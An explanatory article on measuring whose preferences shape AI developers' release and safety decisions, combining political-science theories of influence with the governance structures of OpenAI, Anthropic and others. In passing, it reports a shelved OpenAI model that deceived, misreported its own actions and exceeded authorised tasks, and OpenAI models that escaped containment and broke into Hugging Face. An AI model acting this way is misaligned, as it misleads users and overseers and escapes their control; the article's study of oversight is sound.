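# Whose preferences shape AI developers' release and safety decisions, and how to measure it

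## What does it mean for a group to influence a release or safety decision?

AI developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train general-purpose AI models and release them to the public or to businesses. They choose how thoroughly to test a model, which safeguards to build around it, who may use it, and whether to release it at all. Managers make these choices, but many other people have a stake in them, and commentators regularly claim that one group, such as the investors or the safety staff, really decides. Checking such a claim requires defining "really decides". Political scientists have argued about that definition for some seventy years, mostly in studies of city councils and legislatures, and much of their vocabulary also applies to AI developers.

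A recent case shows why it is needed. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests, gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions in some of them, and tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company's annual developer conference was due to open the next day.

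Different groups had reason to want different outcomes. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without human help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Software developers, whose business OpenAI and Anthropic compete for, stood to gain a stronger tool, though one that might misreport its work to them. Investors presumably wanted the revenue but not another scandal. Researchers and government officials had been calling for stronger oversight since July, when OpenAI models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share open-source AI software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier that same month endorsed a call from Anthropic's executives to slow model development, according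 to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

The decision matched what the critics had asked for, but that doesn't show that they caused it. Perhaps the safety staff applied a fixed standard and would have stopped the model even in a quiet year. Managers may have feared another incident after a bad summer. Or OpenAI may have given up fairly little, since it had added two other models to the GPT-6 line the week before and said that more would follow soon. The public accounts are about equally consistent with all of these explanations.

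### The decisions and the groups

A release decision is a choice to launch, delay, restrict, withdraw or retire a model or feature, such as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety decision is a choice about testing, safeguards, safety rules or pauses in training, such as OpenAI's temporary halt to training some of its most advanced models, reported that same week. In practice the two overlap, because test results often determine launch dates.

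Four broad groups outside top management want things from these decisions:

- Users and the public. This takes in paying subscribers and people who never touch the product but live with its effects.
- Staff, from safety researchers to the sales team, who may want opposite things.
- Investors and business partners: shareholders, the cloud companies that supply computing power, and firms that build their own products on a developer's models.
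- Regulators and other government bodies, including legislators, prosecutors, public testing institutes, and ministries that buy AI services.

A group's preference is what it wants, whether or not anyone voices it. Its stated demands may differ from its preference for tactical reasons. Dür and De Bièvre (2008) point out in *The Question of Interest Group Influence* that bargainers have reason to exaggerate their demands. A group can therefore appear to have lost when it is quite satisfied with the outcome.

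### Influence as a comparison with what would have happened

The political scientist Jack Nagel defined influence in 1975 as "a causal relation" between what an actor wants to happen and what does happen. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) uses this definition to study lobbying, and it applies just as well to influence over AI developers.

A causal claim of this kind implies a comparison with something that never happened. Write D(w) for the decision that a developer makes when a group wants w, holding fixed everything that does not itself depend on what the group wants. The group influenced the decision if

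D(w) ≠ D(w′),

where w′ is something else that the group might realistically have wanted. For GPT-6.1 Astra, keep the test results, the July break-in, the rival products and the managers' own leanings as they were, and imagine that government officials had been content with OpenAI's safeguards. If OpenAI would then have shipped the model in October, the officials influenced the decision. If it would have shelved the model regardless, they did not, however loudly they had called for caution.

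The phrase "does not itself depend on what the group wants" matters because one group's preferences can affect another's demands. If users had wanted something else, sales forecasts would have changed, and investors might have pressed for something else too. That indirect effect is part of the users' influence, and a researcher who held the investors' demands fixed would miss it.

Dahl made this comparison in 1957. He treated power as a relation between people in *The Concept of Power*, and his formula, quoted in SLCC Pressbooks' *The Nature of Political Power*, is that one person has power over another to the extent that he can get the other to do "something that he would not otherwise do". Nagel's wording is looser because, taken literally, it covers a campaign that irritated a company's managers so much that they did the opposite of what it asked. Dür's definition excludes this case by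 adding that the actor shapes the decision in line with her preferences, which is what "influence" ordinarily means.

A group can also fall well short of its aim and still have influence. Dür notes that lobbyists who fail to move a policy their way may have prevented a worse one, because another group was pushing hard in the opposite direction. Similarly, staff who want a model cancelled but get only a month's delay have influenced the release if it would otherwise have gone ahead on schedule.

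The comparison works badly when a decision is overdetermined. If the safety team's objection and fear of regulators would each have been enough to stop a launch, changing what only one of the two groups wanted would not change the decision, so each group appears to have had no influence. Such decisions are probably common in this field, since a bad test result tends to alarm several groups at once. Varying both groups' preferences together shows that the pair mattered, but not how much each group contributed.

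### Access, activity, authority and luck

Influence is easy to confuse with things that are simpler to observe, such as access. Dür and De Bièvre complain that much European research explains which groups get to meet decision-makers but leaves open whether the meetings change any policy. An outside tester who receives a model two weeks before launch has access, but the developer might not postpone anything because of the tester's report.

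A group's visible activity can overstate or understate its influence. Some groups lobby mainly to attract new members or keep existing ones satisfied, so a loud campaign may not be meant to change the decision. A group may also stay silent because it already has what it wants.

Formal authority is the right to make or block a decision. A board may hold that right and approve every launch that managers propose, in which case its preferences may never have changed one. Apparent obedience is also weak evidence of influence. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) gives the example of an armed sentry who threatens to shoot a man in uniform unless he halts. The man halts, but he is a trained soldier who obeys sentries on principle and would have halted for an unarmed one. A developer's compliance with a regulator's guidance may likewise show no influence if the developer had already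 been doing the same thing for years.

The political theorist Brian Barry defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" (quoted in Lukes and Haglund, 2005, *Power and Luck*). He called the amount by which trying raises that probability an actor's decisiveness. The success rate of a group that tries is the sum of the two. For example, a developer might delay a risky launch in seven cases out of ten if its safety staff kept quiet, and in eight out of ten if they objected. Staff who always object would then get their delay 80 per cent of the time, with 70 of those percentage points due to luck and 10 to decisiveness. Someone who only counted wins would wrongly conclude that the safety staff were the dominant group in the company.

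Barry's phrase "without trying" raises a problem that bears directly on investors. Keith Dowding, a political scientist who built on Barry's work, argued that capitalists are "systematically lucky", meaning that the structure of society gives them much of what they want without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that politicians' electoral prospects depend heavily on how businesses behave, so capitalists constrain governments simply by going about their business. A single match between someone's interests and outcomes may be chance, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation when the match recurs systematically. Dowding suggests distinguishing luck from power by seeing what happens when somebody challenges the group's interests, because a group that is merely lucky will be unable to respond.

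Nagel's definition largely settles what counts as influence over release decisions, since it concerns what a group wants, whether or not the group acts on it. Managers might keep launch dates early because they expect investors to object to a delay, and would relax the dates if investors were patient. In that case investors influence the dates even if they never contact the managers. By Barry's wording this would be luck. It seems better to reserve "luck" for getting what one wants without causing it, as when investors want an early launch and managers are hurrying for their own reasons.

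### Influence without a visible dispute

The managers in that example are responding to an anticipated reaction, meaning that they adjust to what a group would do before the group does anything. Bachrach and Baratz take the idea from the political theorist Carl Friedrich and apply it to a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority will probably like. Congress passes them all, so an observer who counted the votes would conclude that the president dominates Congress, even though much of the influence is Congress's over the president. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where the European Commission probably considers what the farm lobbies will say before it proposes a reform.

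For example, a product team at an AI developer might consider building a voice assistant that guesses users' moods from their tone. Someone remarks that a European regulator would object, and the team never writes the proposal. The regulator sends no letter, no executive overrules anyone, and nobody outside the team could know there was anything to decide. But the regulator's preference still has an effect, because the team would have gone ahead if the regulator hadn't minded such features.

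The team may also have guessed wrong. In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz add a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases where someone grudgingly conforms to what he thinks another person wants, then finds that he misread them. If the regulator would have accepted the mood feature, the team's mistaken belief about the regulator held it back. The regulator's preferences influenced the decision through that belief only to the extent that the belief would have changed if the regulator had wanted something else. If people at a company would hold the same mistaken belief whatever regulators wanted, regulators' preferences have no influence through it.

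Agenda-setting is influence over which options come up for decision. Bachrach and Baratz (2011), in *Duas faces do poder*, the Portuguese edition of their 1962 essay "Two Faces of Power", describe a discontented professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent. He may fear that he will look disloyal, expect to be the only one who objects, or think that the institution would permanently shelve any remedy. They argue that whoever creates or reinforces such barriers has power, even though the minutes of the meeting will show no conflict. At an AI developer, the design of a release review could be such a barrier. Suppose that executives who want a launch ask the participants to choose between two release dates. An engineer who thinks that the company should not release the model at all cannot vote for that option, and the record will show general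 agreement on the later date.

Researchers can also miss influence that happens early. Dür imagines a researcher who sees a European directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective, when they had shaped the text before the Commission approved it. For an AI model, this early stage may come months before launch, when managers decide what to train and which tests will count.

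*Nondecisions and Power* (1975) argues that Bachrach and Baratz do not distinguish covert control by particular people from a general bias in an institution's habits, and that their approach does not help empirical research. The criticism has merit. A company may review launches every quarter because an executive wanted less time for objections, or because it has always done so. In principle, we can separate these cases by asking whether the schedule would have been different had the executive wanted something else. If so, it reflects influence. If nobody's wishes would have changed it, the schedule may still favour early launches, but it is not evidence that a group got its way.

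### Channels, and groups that run together

Dür distinguishes four channels through which interest groups influence public policy, and each has a rough counterpart at an AI developer. Groups can lobby decision-makers directly, as staff do when they object in a launch meeting. They can work through public opinion. They can affect who the decision-makers are, as an investor does by naming a director. And they can hold what Dür calls structural power, where decision-makers take account of choices the group makes for its own reasons, such as subscribers cancelling or a cloud company giving a competitor the use of its next data centre. Structural power leaves the fewest traces, since the group doesn't need to tell the decision-makers anything.

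These groups overlap. Many employees hold shares in their company, so an engineer may want both a safer model and a higher valuation. Governments are also customers, and a defence ministry may want a system that a data-protection authority in the same country would like to restrict. Microsoft has both invested in OpenAI and sold it computing power. When such a partner gets its way, it can be impossible to tell whether managers gave in to it as a shareholder or as a supplier, though for many purposes the distinction hardly matters. The distinction between roles matters more with employees, because a protest by those who stand to gain from a share sale could reflect their financial interests, their views as staff, or both.

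Managers also have their own preferences, which offer another explanation for almost every apparent success by an outside group. Altman endorsed a slower pace before the GPT-6.1 Astra decision. If he was sincere, OpenAI's leaders may have needed little persuading. But if he did it to reassure worried officials, their influence may have begun with the endorsement.

Competitors also complicate the comparison by changing what other groups want. When a rival releases a better coding model, users ask for an equivalent, investors get impatient and managers want to catch up, all within days. An early launch then matches the wishes of all three. The rival's release is a common cause, but a researcher who looked only at users would see their demands rise just before the launch and might easily conclude that users caused it.

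Dür compares three general methods researchers use to measure influence. In process tracing, they reconstruct the causal steps that led to one decision and test rival explanations against the evidence. To measure attributed influence, they ask participants or informed observers who influenced the decision, usually in surveys or interviews. In studies of preference attainment, they compare what each group wanted with what the decision-maker did, usually across many decisions. They treat closeness as a sign of influence, though a group that got what it wanted by luck will also score well.

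## Who has the formal authority to release or stop a model?

All three methods depend on knowing who has the authority to decide, because a group must persuade or replace those people to influence a decision. At most AI developers, the chief executive or a small group of managers makes the final decision, while other staff test the model and give advice. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a body outside day-to-day management can also intervene, but the published rules are often vague about the extent of its power.

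This vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These frameworks are the developers' published rules on which risks require which safeguards before they proceed. Most used wording like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive in charge of risk. The scores rate what companies wrote down, so a developer that is careful in practice but documents little would score badly.

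### OpenAI: four steps and one decision-maker

OpenAI set out its procedure in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 rules are probably still in force, because no replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026 on OpenAI's news page, *Safety*. The rules cover only risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Separate policies cover other worries, such as the use of OpenAI's models in political campaigns.

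For a model that OpenAI plans to release, the steps are:

1. Staff run tests for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research itself, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a threshold called "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release, and staff describe them in a Safeguards Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a set of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others.
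3. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and accepts whatever risk remains.
4. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, can review the decision and demand reports from management. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The advisory group has little formal power. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, appoints its chair, and may decide without its participation. Under the framework, the group does not have the ability to "filibuster". Executives may still find it awkward to overrule the group, because colleagues could find out that they ignored a warning. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendations.

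The advisory group's role in the procedure may also be weakening. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews that a model must pass to advance from one stage to the next. It says staff may review the determinations with the advisory group, under the board committee's oversight. If "may" is deliberate, some models could advance without the group's advice, but the word could also be loose drafting in a post for general readers.

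Accounts differ on who carries out the first step. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had in July disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). The reporting lines did change that month. The safety department now answers to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would bring safety engineers into model development and launch decisions much earlier. He may be right, but the change also puts the people who test models under an executive who shares responsibility for producing them.

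The tests matter because they inform a model's classification, which can decide almost as much as the launch decision. Above "High" is a "Critical" threshold, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches it until the company has specified suitable safeguards. A group that influences the classification can therefore affect a release without winning an argument about the launch date. Test scores alone don't determine the classification, since the framework calls for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model.

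OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has its own board, which oversees serious risks for EU purposes, according to the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and EU requirements. The framework does not explicitly give this board the right to stop a release, and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how deployment decisions work.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general

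The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, which in October 2025 became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The Foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It has control despite being a minority shareholder because it holds a special class of shares that carries the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

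The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had investigated the plan and could have fought it in court. Both let it proceed in return for concessions. California's Rob Bonta told Fortune (2025) that these would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and gave priority to safety. Several conditions bear directly on releases:

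- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can stop the release of a new product, according to the Delaware attorney general's statement, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this condition, along with advance notice to the attorney general of significant changes in governance.
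- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This is in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with the company.

The mission clause is unusual because it regulates whose preferences may count. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, considers it the most important of the twenty concessions. But no one can check compliance, which limits the rule's power. A director who wants an early launch for the investors' sake can appeal to the mission by arguing that delay would deprive people of a useful tool or hand the lead to a less careful rival. The clause also binds directors, while the launch decision belongs to the chief executive. Sam Altman holds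 both roles, and it isn't obvious how he would separate them.

The independence condition requires only two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board, so most of the Foundation's directors may also be directors of the company they supervise. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the Foundation's board from the start, as the Associated Press reported in November 2025. The Foundation also gets richer when OpenAI's valuation rises, which gives it a financial interest in the company's commercial success. This is presumably one reason why the mission clause extends to the safety committee's decisions.

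### Anthropic: a chief executive, a risk officer and a trust

Anthropic has often revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3.3 took effect in May 2026. Version 2.2, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, gives the clearest account of who decides. Under that version, staff assessed a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether to proceed. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the underlying report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the procedure did not require either body's consent.

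Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of making the policy work. This means a second person takes part in the decision to release or stop a model, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can decide alone. The officer's independence depends on who holds the post. Jared Kaplan, who took it in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he is hard to intimidate but is not an outsider.

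The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is to elect directors, and when Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to elect a majority of the board within four years. A board majority can replace the chief executive, so the trustees can change who makes release decisions, but only slowly and through the directors. Anthropic also acknowledged in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

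The 2026 revisions brought the Trust closer to individual decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic needs the approval of both the board and the Trust when its case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. This is the closest thing the Trust has to a veto, but it applies only when Anthropic relies on the marginal-risk argument, which its own employees write. Since April 2026 the trustees can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports, approve its choice of reviewers and receive regular briefings, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

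As at OpenAI, much depends on judgments made before the formal decision. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Staff or managers who want a launch to go ahead can therefore argue that a rule doesn't apply yet instead of breaking it.

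### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three large American developers have no equivalent of the Foundation or the Trust. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework required an "appropriate corporate governance body" to approve a model with certain dangerous capabilities before general release, but did not identify the body's members. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Sundar Pichai runs Alphabet, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the shareholder votes because their shares carry ten votes each.

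Meta's framework of the same month allowed a leadership team to approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, is its chairman and chief executive and has about 60 per cent of the votes. xAI has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, controls a majority of its votes.

A founder with most of the votes can replace directors who try to stop a launch. The company's other investors can sell their shares or refuse to lend, but they have no formal power to force or prevent a release.

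The table leaves aside regulators' legal powers, which exist at every developer.

| Developer | Who decides | Who must be consulted | Who can halt a release | Publicly known halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee | Safety Advisory Group, though leadership can act without it | Chief executive; board; Safety and Security Committee | Management shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; none attributed to the committee |
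| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | Board and Trust received the decision beforehand (version 2.2); both must approve in marginal-risk cases (since version 3.0) | Both decision-makers; board; Trust in marginal-risk cases | None attributed to the board or Trust |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed governance body inside Google | Not specified in detail | Alphabet's management and board | None attributed to Alphabet's board |
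| Meta | A leadership team under Zuckerberg | Research and product reviewers | Zuckerberg; board, which he can replace | None attributed to the board |
| xAI | Management under Musk | Not specified in detail | Musk; SpaceX's board, which he can replace | None attributed to the board |

### Holding the right to say no

Knowing who holds these rights narrows the possible explanations for a decision. For example, OpenAI's safety staff have no authority to block a release, so when GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, either someone in leadership agreed with them or the board stepped in. If OpenAI had released the model, everyone who knew the test results and had the right to stop it would have shared responsibility for not doing so.

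The rules don't show whom the person with formal authority was trying to please, and OpenAI often doesn't say who made a decision. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended some research work and wrote that "we paused" certain uses of its models. "We" could mean Altman, a research manager or the board.

Rights can also be hard to use. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that control requires information, independence and time as well as authority, and that a stop power nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's directors used their greatest power by dismissing Altman in November 2023, but he was back within days. Commenting on the company's 2025 restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed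 its values on the business.

Weissman's inference is too quick, because managers may fix whatever the committee would object to before it meets, which leaves no veto on record. Rosenbacke and colleagues allow for this and would rather count decisions that changed after a challenge than count stops. Outsiders can't count either for OpenAI's committee. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that his committee could request delays until particular safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

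### The safety board that Microsoft did not ask

The best-documented case of a bypassed review concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint deployment safety board to review new models for major risks before public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

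A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the Indian tests had involved OpenAI's models. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that small tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The main evidence for the unreviewed tests is therefore an admission by the company with the most reason to deny them. Kokotajlo also claimed that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch once it found out, but he was relying on what colleagues had told him.

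The procedure made the safety board the gatekeeper, but Microsoft had the model on its own computers and could run these tests without asking. That doesn't prove that Microsoft's wishes prevailed over the board's. Microsoft said that the board approved the tests later. If the board would also have approved them in advance, skipping the review changed only the order of events. If people at Microsoft kept quiet because they expected a refusal, the board's views affected how they ran the tests but not whether they ran them. Determining which happened would require messages from the people who planned the tests, and none have become public.

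The episode also exposed a weakness in oversight by OpenAI's own board. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a director learned of the Indian tests from an employee, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned them. The present Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than the joint board had, since it can demand reports and stop a product, but it still relies largely on management to tell it what is about to launch.

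## How can decisions be compared with what each group said it wanted?

Researchers can study preference attainment without reading a company's internal messages, because they need only the groups' positions and the outcomes. The method can therefore cover secret lobbying and even groups that did nothing visible, though Dür thinks it tends to overstate influence.

Such a study has four steps:

1. Choose the decisions by a rule, so that famous disputes don't crowd out routine cases. The political scientist Christine Mahoney asked randomly chosen EU lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently, which gave her 26 issues. A study of AI developers might take every model that three companies released in a given year.
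2. Put each group's position and the outcome on a common scale, such as days of delay.
3. Measure how far each position is from the outcome, and usually also how far it is from a starting point, such as the company's original plan.
4. Look for other causes that could have moved the decision the same way, such as a bad test result or a rival's launch.

The first step can leave out important cases, since a list of released models omits those that a company abandoned before announcing them. Dür finds the same problem in studies that sample from the European Commission's published proposals. Lobbyists may have stopped an initiative before the Commission proposed it, and a study that misses such cases understates the lobbyists' influence.

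Some researchers skip the fourth step and hope that other causes will cancel out over many cases. That works only if those causes are random. If bad test results regularly move launch dates towards what safety staff want, adding more launches to the study won't remove the error.

### Scoring a single decision

Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz applied this approach to 15 EU legislative proposals. For each of four countries, they compared what interest groups wanted with the responsible ministry's first position and with the country's final one. A group's score is its distance from the initial plan minus its distance from the final decision:

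score = |position − initial plan| − |position − final decision|

A positive score means the decision moved towards what the group wanted. Suppose a developer plans to delay a launch by 10 days for extra testing but ends up delaying it by 30. Its safety staff wanted 60 days, its investors wanted no delay, and a regulator wanted 30 days.

| Group | Wanted (days) | Distance from plan | Distance from outcome | Score |
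|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Investors | 0 | 10 | 30 | −20 |
| Regulator | 30 | 20 | 0 | +20 |

The decision moved away from what the investors wanted. Staff and the regulator have the same score, even though the regulator got exactly what it wanted and staff got half. Any group that wanted 30 days or more would score +20, because the delay grew by 20 days toward what it wanted. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether staff, the regulator, both or neither caused the extra delay.

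The result also depends heavily on the starting point. Suppose managers first intended to wait 40 days and switched to the 10-day plan a month later. If we measure from 40 days, staff score −10, while investors and the regulator each score +10. Investors now look like winners, although neither the groups' wishes nor the final decision has changed. An official plan may also be a poor baseline because it already reflects the reactions managers expect. For example, they might plan a 10-day wait because they think the regulator will complain.

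Researchers have chosen various starting points. *Studying Preference Attainment Using Spatial Models* (Vannoni and Dür, 2017) describes a study of EU lobbying that started from the Commission's proposal as it stood before the Commission consulted interest groups, and a British study that started from the government's published proposal. An alternative is the reversion point, meaning what happens if nobody reaches a new decision. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) compared several measures using simulations and data on EU lobbying. Whether a measure included a reversion point affected which groups appeared successful, but how it was included made little difference. For a model launch, the reversion point depends on the company's rules. It is release on the planned date if the launch goes ahead unless someone stops it, and no release if the launch requires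 approval.

### Comparing the groups in pairs

Piet Verschuren and Bas Arts proposed a measure that does separate staff from the regulator. In their method of paired comparisons, which Dür describes, the researcher takes every possible pair of groups and asks which one's position was closer to the final decision. The closer group scores 1 and the other 0, and a tie gives each a half. (The inequality printed in Dür's article is the wrong way round, but his verbal definition is clear.)

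In the example, the regulator's position is 0 days from the outcome, and staff and investors are each 30 days away. The regulator beats both and scores 2. Staff and investors tie, so each scores 0.5. But this creates a new problem, because investors score as well as staff even though the developer tripled the delay over the investors' objections.

Paired comparisons are also more sensitive to tactical positions. Suppose that staff wanted 30 days but asked for 60 to leave room for bargaining. Schneider and Baltz's measure gives them +20 whether the researcher uses their stated demand or what they really wanted. Paired comparisons give them 0.5 for the stated demand and 1.5 for the real one, so exaggerating makes them look weaker. Dür suspects that this penalty for extreme positions explains an odd result in Verschuren and Arts's own example, the 1992 climate convention, where the United States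 scored far below the EU and Japan and barely above the oil-exporting countries.

After calculating the raw scores, the researcher must judge whether each group succeeded because of its influence or for another reason, such as having a powerful ally that wanted the same thing. This takes a lot of evidence, and the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n groups, rises from 3 for three groups to 45 for ten.

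Adding up scores over many decisions also requires choosing how much weight to give each issue, because groups care about some issues much more than others. Suppose a regulator loses on four minor questions about a model's documentation and wins on the one that matters to it, whether the model can give detailed help with making a virus. Its success rate is 20 per cent if all five questions count equally, but 60 per cent if the virus question counts six times as much as each of the others. There is no obvious way to choose the weights. The money or staff time a group spends on an issue is some guide, though a group may spend little because it expects to win anyway.

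Groups that did not campaign at all are also worth including. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) used a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, and found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. On Covid policy, business groups and economically important sectors also had an advantage. The study interprets this as structural power, which is plausible, but the scores are the leaders' own impressions, and large organisations may have wanted less controversial things. Similarly, if a cloud supplier that did not lobby benefited as much from an AI developer's decisions as one that did, that would be a reason to doubt the value of lobbying, but not necessarily the suppliers' influence.

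### Nearly two thousand policies

The best-known large study of this kind is about American government. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that each asked a national sample whether they favoured or opposed a specific policy change. They estimated support among people with a median income, whom they call average citizens, and among people at the 90th income percentile, who stand in for the economic elite. Then they checked whether the government made each change within four years.

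They also recorded where powerful interest groups stood, and combined these positions into one number:

alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

A group that was only somewhat in favour or against counted as half. The logarithms reflect the assumption that each additional ally adds less than the one before.

Each of the three sets of preferences predicted policy when taken alone. Gilens and Page then put all three into a single regression, a statistical model that estimates how the outcome varies with each predictor while the others stay fixed. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficients for the affluent (0.76) and for interest groups (0.56) stayed large. With the other two sets of preferences neutral, a policy change had an 18 per cent chance of adoption if only a fifth of affluent people supported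 it, and a 45 per cent chance if four fifths did. The chance stayed near 30 per cent whether few or many average citizens were in favour.

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, though they often get what they want because affluent people want it too. The raw correlation between the two groups' preferences was 0.94, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one. It fell to 0.78 after a correction for survey errors that affected both groups alike.

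Gilens and Page's design has two features that a study of AI developers could copy. First, the survey questions covered many policies that Congress never seriously considered, so the data include at least some non-decisions, although Gilens and Page cannot tell whether officials rejected a proposal or ignored it. Second, the analysis included several groups at once, so they could estimate how well each group's preferences predicted policy after accounting for what the other groups wanted.

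Gilens and Page's three predictors together accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Their "elite" are people at the 90th income percentile, whose household income was only about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page argue that truly wealthy people probably have even more influence, but their data contain no direct evidence of it.

### The dispute over who wins

Bashir (2015) argued that the two groups' preferences were too similar for the regression to separate their effects. He generated artificial data in which average citizens had a sizeable true coefficient of about 0.4, and the method still estimated it to be near zero in more than 20 per cent of trials.

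Gilens disputes the simulation, and he seems to be right. Bashir turned his artificial outcomes into yes-or-no values in a way that shrank the coefficient he had set. He then kept only the data sets that resembled the real one in certain respects, about one in twenty. When Gilens ran the same code without these two steps, fewer than 1 per cent of the estimates were near zero. The rarity of artificial data sets resembling the real one is also some evidence against a coefficient as large as 0.4.

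Bashir's simpler objection holds up better. Gilens and Page wrote that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organised interests, it generally loses. Bashir found 185 cases in which average and affluent citizens were on opposite sides, and average citizens got their way in 47 per cent of them. In *When do the rich win*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien report that the rich won 53 per cent of disagreements. Their figure adds little independent support, because both papers re-examine Gilens and Page's work and the two percentages add up to 100. With 185 cases, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the affluent's lead could easily be due to chance.

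Two groups can win about equally often even when one has far more influence. When the two groups disagreed, average citizens more often favoured leaving things as they were, and American government makes most changes difficult. Even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43 per cent of the time. Average citizens may therefore have won many of these disputes by luck. The default may be the opposite for AI launches. If most models are released roughly on schedule whatever anyone says, investors who want quick launches will usually get them, even if they had little effect on the decisions.

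Peter Enns, another political scientist, found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even where middle-income and rich people differed, policy ended up about where it would be if politicians had followed the middle and ignored the rich. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that agreeing with policy is different from influencing it. Both points seem right, since they answer different questions.

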